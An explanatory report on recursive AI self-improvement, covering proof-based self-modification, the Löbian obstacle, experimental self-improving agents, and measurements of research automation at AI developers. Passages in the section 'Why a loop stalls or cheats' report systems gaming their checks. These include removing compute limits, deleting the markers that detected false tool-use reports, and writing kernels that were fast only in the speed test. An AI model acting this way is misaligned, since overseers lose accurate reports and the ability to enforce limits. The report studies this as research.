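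The theorem guarantees less than the word "optimal" suggests. It only compares rewriting now with waiting, given a particular set of axioms and a particular searcher. The machine might never find a rewrite it can prove worthwhile, or might take longer than the age of the universe to find one.

Some proofs would be easy. If a change doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher, the machine can prove that the change is worth the moment it takes, without calculating how much reward it will eventually earn. But because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some real improvements may be impossible to prove. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". This seems wrong, because people often adopt improvements based on evidence. Nobody proved that today's neural networks would work before training them, so a Gödel machine that required a proof would have rejected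 them.

The search is also very slow. It tries many proof-finding programs at once and gives longer programs a much smaller share of the time. In the simplest version, each extra bit of length halves the share. If the program that finds the right proof is 100 bits long, the search could take about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, times as long as that program would alone and still meet Schmidhuber's guarantee. A computer that does a billion billion steps a second could spend 40,000 years on each of the program's steps. The machine might later prove that a faster searcher was better, but it would have to use the slow one to find that proof.

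Chalmers noted in 2010 that nobody had implemented a Gödel machine and that there were large practical obstacles to doing so. Zhang and colleagues report that people who build self-improving systems have since given up on proving that each change is an improvement, and use tests and statistical estimates instead.

### The Löbian obstacle

Proof has a further problem, which faster computers wouldn't solve. Suppose a program, A, controls the pump for a water tank and switches it on only after proving that the tank won't overflow. Its programmers offer to replace it with B, which has the same axioms and follows the same rule but finds proofs twice as fast. To a person, B is obviously safe, because it acts only on what it has proved, and what it proves is true.

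A can confirm the first half of this by reading B's code. The second half is difficult because B has the same axioms as A. The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if a system of this kind can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true", it can already prove S. So if A could prove that the pump is safe at every moment when B proves it safe, A could also prove that the pump is safe at every moment, including when the tank is full. B could prove this too, so it would run the pump when the tank was full and flood the building.

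The simplest case is the statement 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, proving "if I can prove that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to proving that the axioms never lead to 0 = 1, which means they are consistent. Gödel had already shown that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

So a consistent system can't in general prove that everything an equally strong successor proves is true, a limit called the Löbian obstacle. A could check any particular proof from B, but it has to approve B before knowing what B will prove. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announces a paper on the problem by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, connects this to what it calls the Vingean principle, that nobody can predict a smarter mind in detail.

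*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows that Gödel machines meet the obstacle too. Such a machine can't prove that a successor with the same axioms can be trusted. It even has trouble evaluating the option of staying as it is, because it can't prove that its present axioms are consistent. If they are inconsistent, the machine can prove anything, so it might happen to approve the best possible action. It therefore can't use the usual argument to show that a rewrite is strictly better than no rewrite, though it might still find some other justification.

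Simply adding an axiom that successors are trustworthy makes things worse. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, a minute later it will either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed anyway. It trusts its later proofs, so it concludes that waiting is fine. A minute later it is in the same situation and reasons the same way, so it never presses the button. An agent without the extra axiom can't complete this argument, and it presses the button at once. Any solution to the Löbian obstacle must avoid this "procrastination paradox".

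Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the problem in a 2013 paper on "tiling agents". LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes an agent as tiling when it produces successors of its own kind, as a floor repeats one tile. One solution Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss is to make each successor's axioms slightly weaker. If ordinary set theory is level 0, level 1 adds an axiom that whatever level 0 proves is true, level 2 adds the same kind of axiom about level 1, and so on. An agent that starts at level 7 can approve a successor at level 6, but after seven rewrites it reaches level 0 and can't approve another in this way.

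Fallenstein found a series of systems that can continue indefinitely, with each system able to trust the next, but only about statements of a limited form. A computer must be able to check the statement separately for each moment, as with "the tank will never overflow". Many safety conditions have this form, at least in a world that a computer could simulate.

Other researchers have tried to avoid the obstacle by changing the problem. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers letting the successor think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean limiting the parts of its code it may rewrite. Paul Christiano and colleagues replaced proofs with probabilities, but the procrastination paradox came back in almost the same form. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge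 and belief also face the obstacle, and offers two that avoid it. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the results so far apply only to limited kinds of agent, such as one that seeks a good enough outcome rather than the best one.

None of this prevents machines from improving themselves. Developers replace one AI model with another without proving that the new one reasons correctly, and MIRI thought it unlikely that real agents would rely entirely on proofs. The obstacle matters more to someone who wants a guarantee that a system's aims will survive many rewrites. If each rewrite has a 1 percent chance of corrupting the aims, they have only a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred rewrites. An intelligence explosion could still happen as long as the corrupted systems kept building successors, but those successors might not do what the original designer wanted.

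### A signal in place of proof

A system that can't prove its changes are worthwhile needs another way to judge them. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that every improvement loop is "a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". A loop can improve a system only as far as that signal allows. Their survey ranks the signals from most to least reliable.

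| Signal | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | A program that checks mathematical proofs | Works only for what people can state formally |
| Results of running something | Software tests | A program can pass every test and still be wrong |
| Learned judge | A model that grades another model's answers | The judge makes mistakes, and a system can learn to exploit them |
| The system's own assessment | Its confidence in an answer | It may be confidently wrong |

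Researchers have demonstrated more self-improvement where the signal is more reliable. Chen and colleagues call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Part of it may be an illusion, since improvement is also easiest to demonstrate where it can be measured well.

The Mirror Loop study, which they describe, gives more direct evidence. Models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds, with nothing from outside to check it against. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 percent over those rounds, so the models were increasingly just rewording what they had. When the researchers added a single outside check in the third round, the models started making progress again.

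A system that rewards itself can get worse with training. If the same network produces an answer and judges it, it is likely to overlook the same things in both roles. Training then over-rewards the system's confident mistakes the most, which makes them more common. Models trained repeatedly on their own output also tend to lose the rarer kinds of material, though mixing in outside data helps. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody knows the minimum amount of outside information needed.

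Better checking can't remove the problem entirely. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) considers an automatic gate that must accept or reject every proposed update. Suppose the present program scores 0 and a better one would score 1. Someone then proposes a program that runs the gate on its own code and scores 0 if the gate accepts it, or 1 if the gate rejects it. Accepting this program lets through an update that improves nothing, while rejecting it blocks a real improvement. So no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and nothing else. A gate that makes random choices can't do it reliably either.

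Moser and colleagues acknowledge that, for a simple gate, this is close to a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953. It also leaves plenty of room for progress, because a cautious gate can avoid every bad update if it can reject some good ones. However, a system that has learned what its tests check for is a practical counterpart to the perverse program.

Guarantees become possible again if the gate runs a fixed set of tests on a limited number of proposals, since it can then check every proposal. But they apply only to the test score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the test score rises at every step while the true score falls. This could happen if a test covered 100 of the 10,000 tasks that matter, and each update fixed one task in the test but broke two outside it. After 50 updates, the test score would be up by 50, but the system could do 50 fewer tasks overall.

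The usual precaution is to judge the final system on tasks that played no part in choosing the updates. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) examines whether published studies of self-improvement did this and whether they ran a control, such as repeating the process with shuffled feedback. A system that improves just as much when the feedback is shuffled isn't learning from the feedback.

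### Choosing what to improve

Even an accurate test of performance may be the wrong test for a designer who wants a long series of improvements. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues studied coding agents that edit their own code, and found a mismatch between an agent's score on programming tests and its potential for further self-improvement. For example, an agent that scores 60 might have descendants that never get past 62, while another that scores 50 has descendants that reach 80. A designer who always kept the highest scorer would discard the second agent. Their method therefore estimates an agent's potential from how its descendants perform, which is closer to what an intelligence explosion requires but takes longer to measure.

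Research judgement, in which Anthropic's engineers still had an advantage over its models in mid-2026, is even harder to test. Chen and colleagues divide choosing a research direction into two tasks. One is judging whether a proposed project is sound, which researchers can test. The benchmark SoundnessBench uses 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, along with the reviewers' soundness scores. Twelve leading models were too optimistic about the proposals to be reliable judges on their own.

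The other task is to come up with the questions and to notice when one is no longer worth answering. A better judge of answers doesn't help with that. A system could get accurate feedback and improve steadily, yet spend years perfecting something that no longer matters, such as a training method for a kind of network that everyone else has abandoned. Nothing inside its loop would reveal the mistake, because its scores would still be improving.

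A designer could leave this part to people, at least at first, but those people would then be a bottleneck of the kind described earlier. They would slow the process more if the system often needed a new direction.

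## What have self-improving programs done so far?

Since the 1970s, computer scientists have been building programs that improve parts of themselves. Each could change only some of its parts, and people supplied the rest. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) counts self-improvement as recursive only if a change that the program keeps affects how it produces the next improvement.

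Most recent systems consist of a language model and a scaffold. The model's abilities depend on its weights, the numbers that developers set by training it. The scaffold is the ordinary code around the model, which gives it instructions and tools and acts on its answers. Rewriting the scaffold requires no training, so most self-improving systems have changed only the scaffold.

### Eurisko and the Self-Taught Optimizer

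The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began work on Eurisko in 1976. His earlier program, AM, had explored mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb, about which ideas were worth pursuing. Lenat and Brown wrote in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM seemed to be limited mainly by its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Eurisko could also work on its heuristics, including the ones for changing heuristics.

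In 1981 Eurisko easily won a tournament of the war game Traveller, in which players design fleets of spaceships. The journalist George Johnson wrote that it designed its fleet on principles it had discovered itself, with some help from Lenat. But Lenat had to encode knowledge of each new field by hand. This frustrated him, so he started Cyc, a project to give computers common-sense knowledge.

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, used GPT-4, a language model with knowledge of many fields, in a short program called an improver. The improver asks the model for better versions of a piece of code and keeps the one with the highest score. They then ran the improver on its own code. Over one to three rounds, the new improvers got better results on a puzzle about finding a hidden rule from unreliable examples. One of them also did better than the original on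 five other tasks. On one kind of logic puzzle, it scored 75 percent, compared with 21 percent for the original.

With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the same loop made the results worse. This resembles von Neumann's idea of a critical size, below which each machine builds a worse one. STOP never changed GPT-4's weights, so Zelikman and colleagues say it is "not full recursive self-improvement".

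### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a complete coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. The theoretical Gödel machine makes a change only after proving that it helps, but this system makes the change and then tests it. The agent could rewrite its own Python code, but the language model, the coding tests and the rules for choosing which agent to modify next stayed fixed.

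The system keeps an archive of every agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than the agent it came from, because a poor design may lead to a good one later. The best agent on SWE-bench, a test that uses problems from real Python projects, has two ancestors that scored lower than their parents.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench had risen from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, its score rose from 14 to 38 percent on the 50 tasks used during the run. On the full test, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent, a gain almost a third smaller.

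The rest seems to be real. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, a benchmark that wasn't used to select it. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5 percent on SWE-bench, while the original agent scored 19 percent with the same model. Most of the improvements were sensible engineering, such as replacing a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, or making several attempts and choosing the best.

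Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. Performance improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. This is good evidence that the improved agents were also better at making improvements. The team left open whether a longer run would keep producing gains. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

### One turn of the loop

The following example uses the Darwin Gödel Machine's procedure for SWE-bench with invented scores.

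1. The system chooses a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few working offspring. Suppose that agent A scores 40 percent and has seven offspring, while B scores 30 percent and has one. If the chance of selection is proportional to the score divided by one plus the number of offspring, A gets 40/8 = 5 and B gets 30/2 = 15. B is three times as likely to be chosen.
2. B examines the records of its own test. It finds that it often damages a file by rewriting all of it to change one line, and proposes a tool that replaces only a chosen piece of text.
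3. B adds the tool to a copy of its own code. The result is a new agent, C.
4. C attempts 10 tasks, to check that it can still edit code, and then 50 more. It solves 27 of the 60, or 45 percent. This is above 40 percent and among the two best scores in the archive, so C attempts another 140 tasks. It solves 84 of the 200 in total, or 42 percent.
5. C enters the archive with a score of 42 percent and can now become a parent.

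The language model supplies the ideas in steps 2 and 3, and the other steps follow rules that people wrote. The extra tasks in step 4 matter because 60 tasks are too few to measure an agent's ability precisely.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves programs that people give it, including some that Google uses to train the models behind AlphaEvolve. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain that a user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a function that scores each new version. Two Gemini models propose changes, and AlphaEvolve stores a varied set of good programs as starting points for further changes. The evaluator and the models' weights don't change during a run.

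Google used the system on four parts of its computing stack:

- **Data centres.** AlphaEvolve found a short formula for assigning jobs to machines. Engineers tested it on recent workloads that had played no part in the search, then introduced it across Google's data centres. It recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources.
- **Training.** It made a kernel, a small program that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training, 23 percent faster on average. This reduced Gemini's total training time by 1 percent.
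- **Chips.** It removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in a planned AI chip, although other design software found the same saving independently.
- **Running models.** It made another kernel, used when a trained model is running, 32 percent faster.

The training result is a small example of a bottleneck. If making the kernel 23 percent faster saved only 1 percent of the training time, the kernel took up only about 5 percent of that time, so even an infinitely fast kernel could not have saved more than that.

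AlphaEvolve's improvements to Gemini can in turn improve AlphaEvolve. But Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say that the feedback takes months. If each round cut training time by another 1 percent, halving it would take 69 rounds, or about 17 years at four rounds a year. Progress could be faster if AlphaEvolve worked on many components at once, or slower if the easiest savings came first.

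The saving in engineers' time may matter more. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimise a kernel from several months to days, though Google DeepMind (2025) said in its announcement that the work had previously taken weeks.

### Improving the improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed, handwritten procedure to select what each agent should improve. This worked because modifying a coding agent is itself a coding task, so an agent's gains in coding could also help it rewrite itself, whereas gains in a skill such as writing poetry might not.

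In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore made the procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program containing a part that does the task and a part that makes improvements, and it can rewrite either. The team tested it on predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and on designing rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores on tasks the systems had not seen.

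| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagent | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The starting agent scored zero in paper review only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so the rise from zero is less impressive than it looks. The hyperagent's lead over the hand-adapted system was not statistically significant. On coding, the hyperagent did about as well as the original Darwin Gödel Machine.

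In a more informative experiment, the researchers took improvers from earlier runs, stopped them from changing any further, and gave each 50 attempts to produce a better agent for the unfamiliar task of grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The starting improver typically made no gains, but improvers developed in the hyperagent runs made large ones. They had acquired useful general techniques, such as keeping a memory and tracking performance. So their ability to improve agents had itself improved and carried over to a new field. The language models and the evaluation stayed fixed, though, and the team says the results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

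*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another self-improving system, Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

### Changing the weights

A better scaffold can only make better use of the model inside it. In *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), an agent could choose between rewriting another model's scaffold and training that model's weights. One task was to pick the right charge in Chinese criminal cases from 191 possibilities. Changes to the scaffold raised accuracy from 13.5 to 50 percent and then stopped helping. The agent switched to training the weights, and accuracy reached 70.1 percent.

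The final figure should be treated with caution because the model was rewarded during training for programs that did well on the test cases, so it may have partly learned the test. SIA shows that an AI system can manage some of another model's training, but it isn't recursive because the agent in charge never improved.

SelfWrite, a system described in *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026), came closer to Good's picture. Developers normally train a model with an algorithm that calculates how each weight should change. In SelfWrite, the model writes a program that changes its own weights directly. It examines how its network behaves when it gets mathematics problems right or wrong, then proposes eight edits. The system tests each edit on 500 hidden problems and keeps the best one if it helps. The edited model then writes the next set of edits.

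The accepted edits added 1.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7 percentage points, and the fifth generation added nothing. Luck probably accounts for some of this, since the best of eight useless edits will often look slightly helpful. On 500 problems that were not used to select the edits, accuracy rose from 76.3 to 77.75 percent. The model attempted each problem four times, so the increase is 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. This result suggests that a model can make useful changes to its own weights, but the gain is small and shows no sign of accelerating.

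### The clearest curve so far

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-day run of a system called AIDE². The system rewrites the scaffold of an agent that does AI research tasks, such as training a model or improving another agent's prompts. Each version of the agent is graded on data it can't see while working. All versions get the same budget, so a higher grade means more efficient research.

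The system made 99 proposals and accepted seven of them (numbers 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85). The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. After the first two improvements, the gains became less frequent but continued, at about one in every 16 proposals. In two other runs, the system accepted only two and four changes.

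The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside tests, including one on weather forecasting, which was unlike anything used in the selection. The final agent uses far shorter prompts and balances several strategies, while the first version always built on its best attempt so far.

But the engineers' agent proposed all the changes in this run and stayed the same throughout, so the improved agents weren't improving themselves. Srikanth and colleagues tested self-improvement separately in an "ignition test". They put version 47 in charge of three new runs and the engineers' agent in charge of three others, all starting from version 47. After 50 rounds, the average grade was 0.780 in the runs led by version 47 and 0.782 in the others. Version 47's runs got close to their final grade in about 20 rounds, compared with 40 for the engineers' agent, but the results varied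 too much to tell from three runs each whether version 47 was the better improver. More runs would have been too expensive.

This comparison matters more for runaway improvement than the rise in the grade does, because improvements feed back only if a better research agent is also better at producing the next one.

### Why a loop stalls or cheats

A loop that keeps the same language model can run out of new ways to use it, and the tasks still unsolved are usually the hard ones. As the real gains get smaller, they become harder to distinguish from luck. If 80 equally good agents each have an even chance of solving any of 60 tasks, the luckiest will probably solve about 39, or 65 percent. A loop that keeps the highest scorer will record a large improvement even though that agent is no better than the rest. A better agent may then fail to beat the inflated score.

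Even real gains may be specific to the test. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) cites several studies in which scaffolds tuned on one set of tasks worked less well on others.

A loop keeps whatever scores well, so it can also raise the score without doing the task, even with no intention to cheat. One of Eurisko's rules earned nearly the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program found something valuable. In STOP, the researchers at first wrote limits on computing use into the improver's instructions, but later versions of the improver removed them. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried to stop agents from falsely reporting tool use, one agent got a perfect score by deleting the markers used to detect false reports.

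Hidden tests help detect gains that don't carry over to real use. Srikanth and colleagues checked whether their agents wrote kernels that ran fast in an isolated speed test but lost the advantage in real training. The first agent wrote such kernels in 55 percent of 38 cases and the last in 32 percent, although nobody had selected the agents for honesty. The last agent also made a useful repair to a scoring script that crashed whenever a single case failed, but the same ability could also let an agent corrupt its own scoring.

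### What people still supply

The requirement for a runaway that these systems come closest to meeting is a method that works beyond the human level, at least on narrow problems. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method of the previous 56 years. Some systems also produce successors that can continue the work, and the Darwin Gödel Machine discards any that can't edit code. It is much harder to check whether a successor keeps the system's aims, and a lower rate of cheating on kernels is only slight evidence that it does.

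In every case, people chose the tasks and decided how to score them. This can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve can't work these out itself, and its developers say its main limitation is that it needs an automatic evaluator.

People also supplied the computing power and nearly all of the research judgement. The systems improved scaffolds, kernels and small parts of a model's weights, but none of them designed and trained a new large model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues left that for future work because it would require computing power and add complexity. Until a system can do it, the largest step in each generation depends on a developer's staff and the AI tools they use.

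## How much of their own research have AI developers automated?

Anthropic and OpenAI have handed much of their programming and a growing share of their experiments to AI, but people still decide what to research. Both companies published figures on this in 2026, and outside evaluators added their own. Some measure how much work the AI does, and others measure how much faster the models improve as a result. Runaway improvement depends on that speed, which has increased much less than the amount of work done by AI would suggest.

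In its June account, "When AI builds itself", Anthropic defined recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". A system that did everything except decide what to try next would not meet this definition. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached this point and that reaching it was not inevitable, but that it might happen before most institutions are ready.

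### Eight times as much code

As noted earlier, Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code merged at Anthropic, and each engineer merges eight times as much as in 2024. These figures measure the quantity of code, not its quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the eightfold rise implies about research.

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, such as thinking and interpreting results. Kwa uses a standard formula from economics, in which research output is the square root of the amount of code multiplied by the square root of the amount of other work. With eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of √8, or 2.83. This result hardly changes if code can replace other work somewhat more or less easily than in the formula. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important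 code, the figure falls to between 2.3 and 2.7, and Kwa settles on about 2.5.

Each project must now involve far more code than before. If projects still needed the same amount of code and other work, researchers could finish at most twice as many, and would write at most twice as much code, even if coding took them no time. Some of the extra code is useful work that people used to put off. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. Some of it is probably padding. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code for a task when they could use AI, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. If Anthropic's code is padded to the same degree, Kwa's estimate of the gain per researcher falls to a factor of about two.

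Research also needs chips, so a company whose researchers get 2.83 times as much done doesn't progress 2.83 times as fast. Kwa estimates the overall pace by raising the researchers' gain to the power 0.55, a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. By this rule, the company progresses only 1.77 times as fast, and its researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double its pace. Kwa says others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

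Staff surveys give higher figures. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's best model as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Such estimates can be badly wrong, as in METR's 2025 trial, where experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

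METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but reported in February that many more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI (METR, 2026). AI probably helps those developers most, so the trial probably underestimates the gain. Finding a comparison group also gets harder as AI improves. In addition, METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part.

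### Experiments and next steps

Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code left, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster. But the comparison between people and models is fair because they had the same task.

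In a more open-ended project from April 2026, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to investigate whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

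Anthropic also tried to test research judgement directly. Its researchers searched real work sessions from early 2026 for moments when a person had taken an unhelpful direction, and found 129. They showed Claude the session up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the person or the model had proposed the better step. It preferred the model's step 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64 percent for Mythos Preview in April 2026. With so few cases, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way.

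These were all moments when the person had chosen badly, so a model could win just by making a sensible choice. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the person's next step had been good, and the models won only about 20 percent of the time. At those rates, a model would match the researchers overall only if about two-thirds of their decisions were bad. The improvement from 51 to 64 percent is still evidence of progress, since both models were tested on the same moments.

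### "Twice as fast"

None of these tests shows how much faster the models themselves are improving. METR tried to measure that with unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews, and examined records of test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 times or three times as fast would not have surprised it.

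Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) shortened this to a claim that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. It left out the restriction to well-specified tasks, where progress is easiest to see.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index, which combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Whether progress has doubled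 also depends on how far apart the index places its points, and Chalmers's argument had the same problem with scales.

METR also got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included other developers' models in the analysis. It said the index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on the share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

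If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the original, so AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7. This is close to the 1.77 that Kwa calculated in July from the amount of code. The two calculations use different data, so their agreement is mildly encouraging, but both are uncertain enough that it could be a coincidence.

In October, Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even if the staff were right, the company would not progress 12 times as fast, because experiments that are quick to set up may still have to wait for chips, and many of them may fail.

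Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning because of Anthropic's redactions. These cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, the two things that would help most in judging whether the acceleration will continue. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

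In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In a private version, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public statement may have been accurate, but readers would hardly have guessed from it how close the estimate was to a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

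### Tests and real tasks

METR's other main measure is the "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a set of new, harder tasks by November 2026. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which means it was growing roughly tenfold a year. If that continued, models would have a time horizon of almost seven working weeks by November 2027.

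Most of these tasks involve software, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, covers the work that the company's researchers actually give to AI agents, and the results are much less impressive. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated success rates for tasks of different lengths.

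| Time a person would need | Completed without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents completed slightly under half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By METR's definition, that is a time horizon of a few hours, roughly a tenth of the 27 hours in METR's tests. The comparison is loose because the two organisations used different models and different criteria for success. But a gap this large suggests that tidy tests overstate what agents can do alone in a working company, where instructions are vague and much of the necessary knowledge is not written down.

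Still, agents at OpenAI are improving quickly. In October they did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of real work tasks they can complete at a given success rate must have more than doubled in seven months.

The averages cover tasks with very different success rates. OpenAI estimated a success rate of 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. A company could therefore automate the first job almost completely and still have to wait for its engineers to do the second.

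The 46 percent covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so it is also not the share of OpenAI's research that AI does. It could rise because the agents got better or because researchers learned which tasks suit them. It could also stay flat while the agents improved, if researchers responded by giving them harder work.

An earlier OpenAI report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), describes in more detail how researchers use the agents. In mid-August the agents together ran for 3.1 working days for every day a person worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, a figure that had grown to $2,400 by the November report. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the figure for top researchers at up to $23,000. Researchers also asked one another for technical help less often, and one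 team stopped holding its help sessions. But high-level planning remained a very small fraction of what the agents wrote.

OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

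### Work that is hard to grade

Epoch AI tested models on work its staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models covered met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task.

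The best model, Fable 5.2, scored 82 percent. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, though, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This preference would be a serious problem in a self-improving system, which has to recognise when an alternative is better than what it has.

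Epoch's results also cast some doubt on the index behind METR's estimate, because they show that two models can score about the same on the usual tests and differ a good deal in how useful they are to a research organisation. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 score about the same on Epoch's version of the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra was 17 points behind on Epoch's real work.

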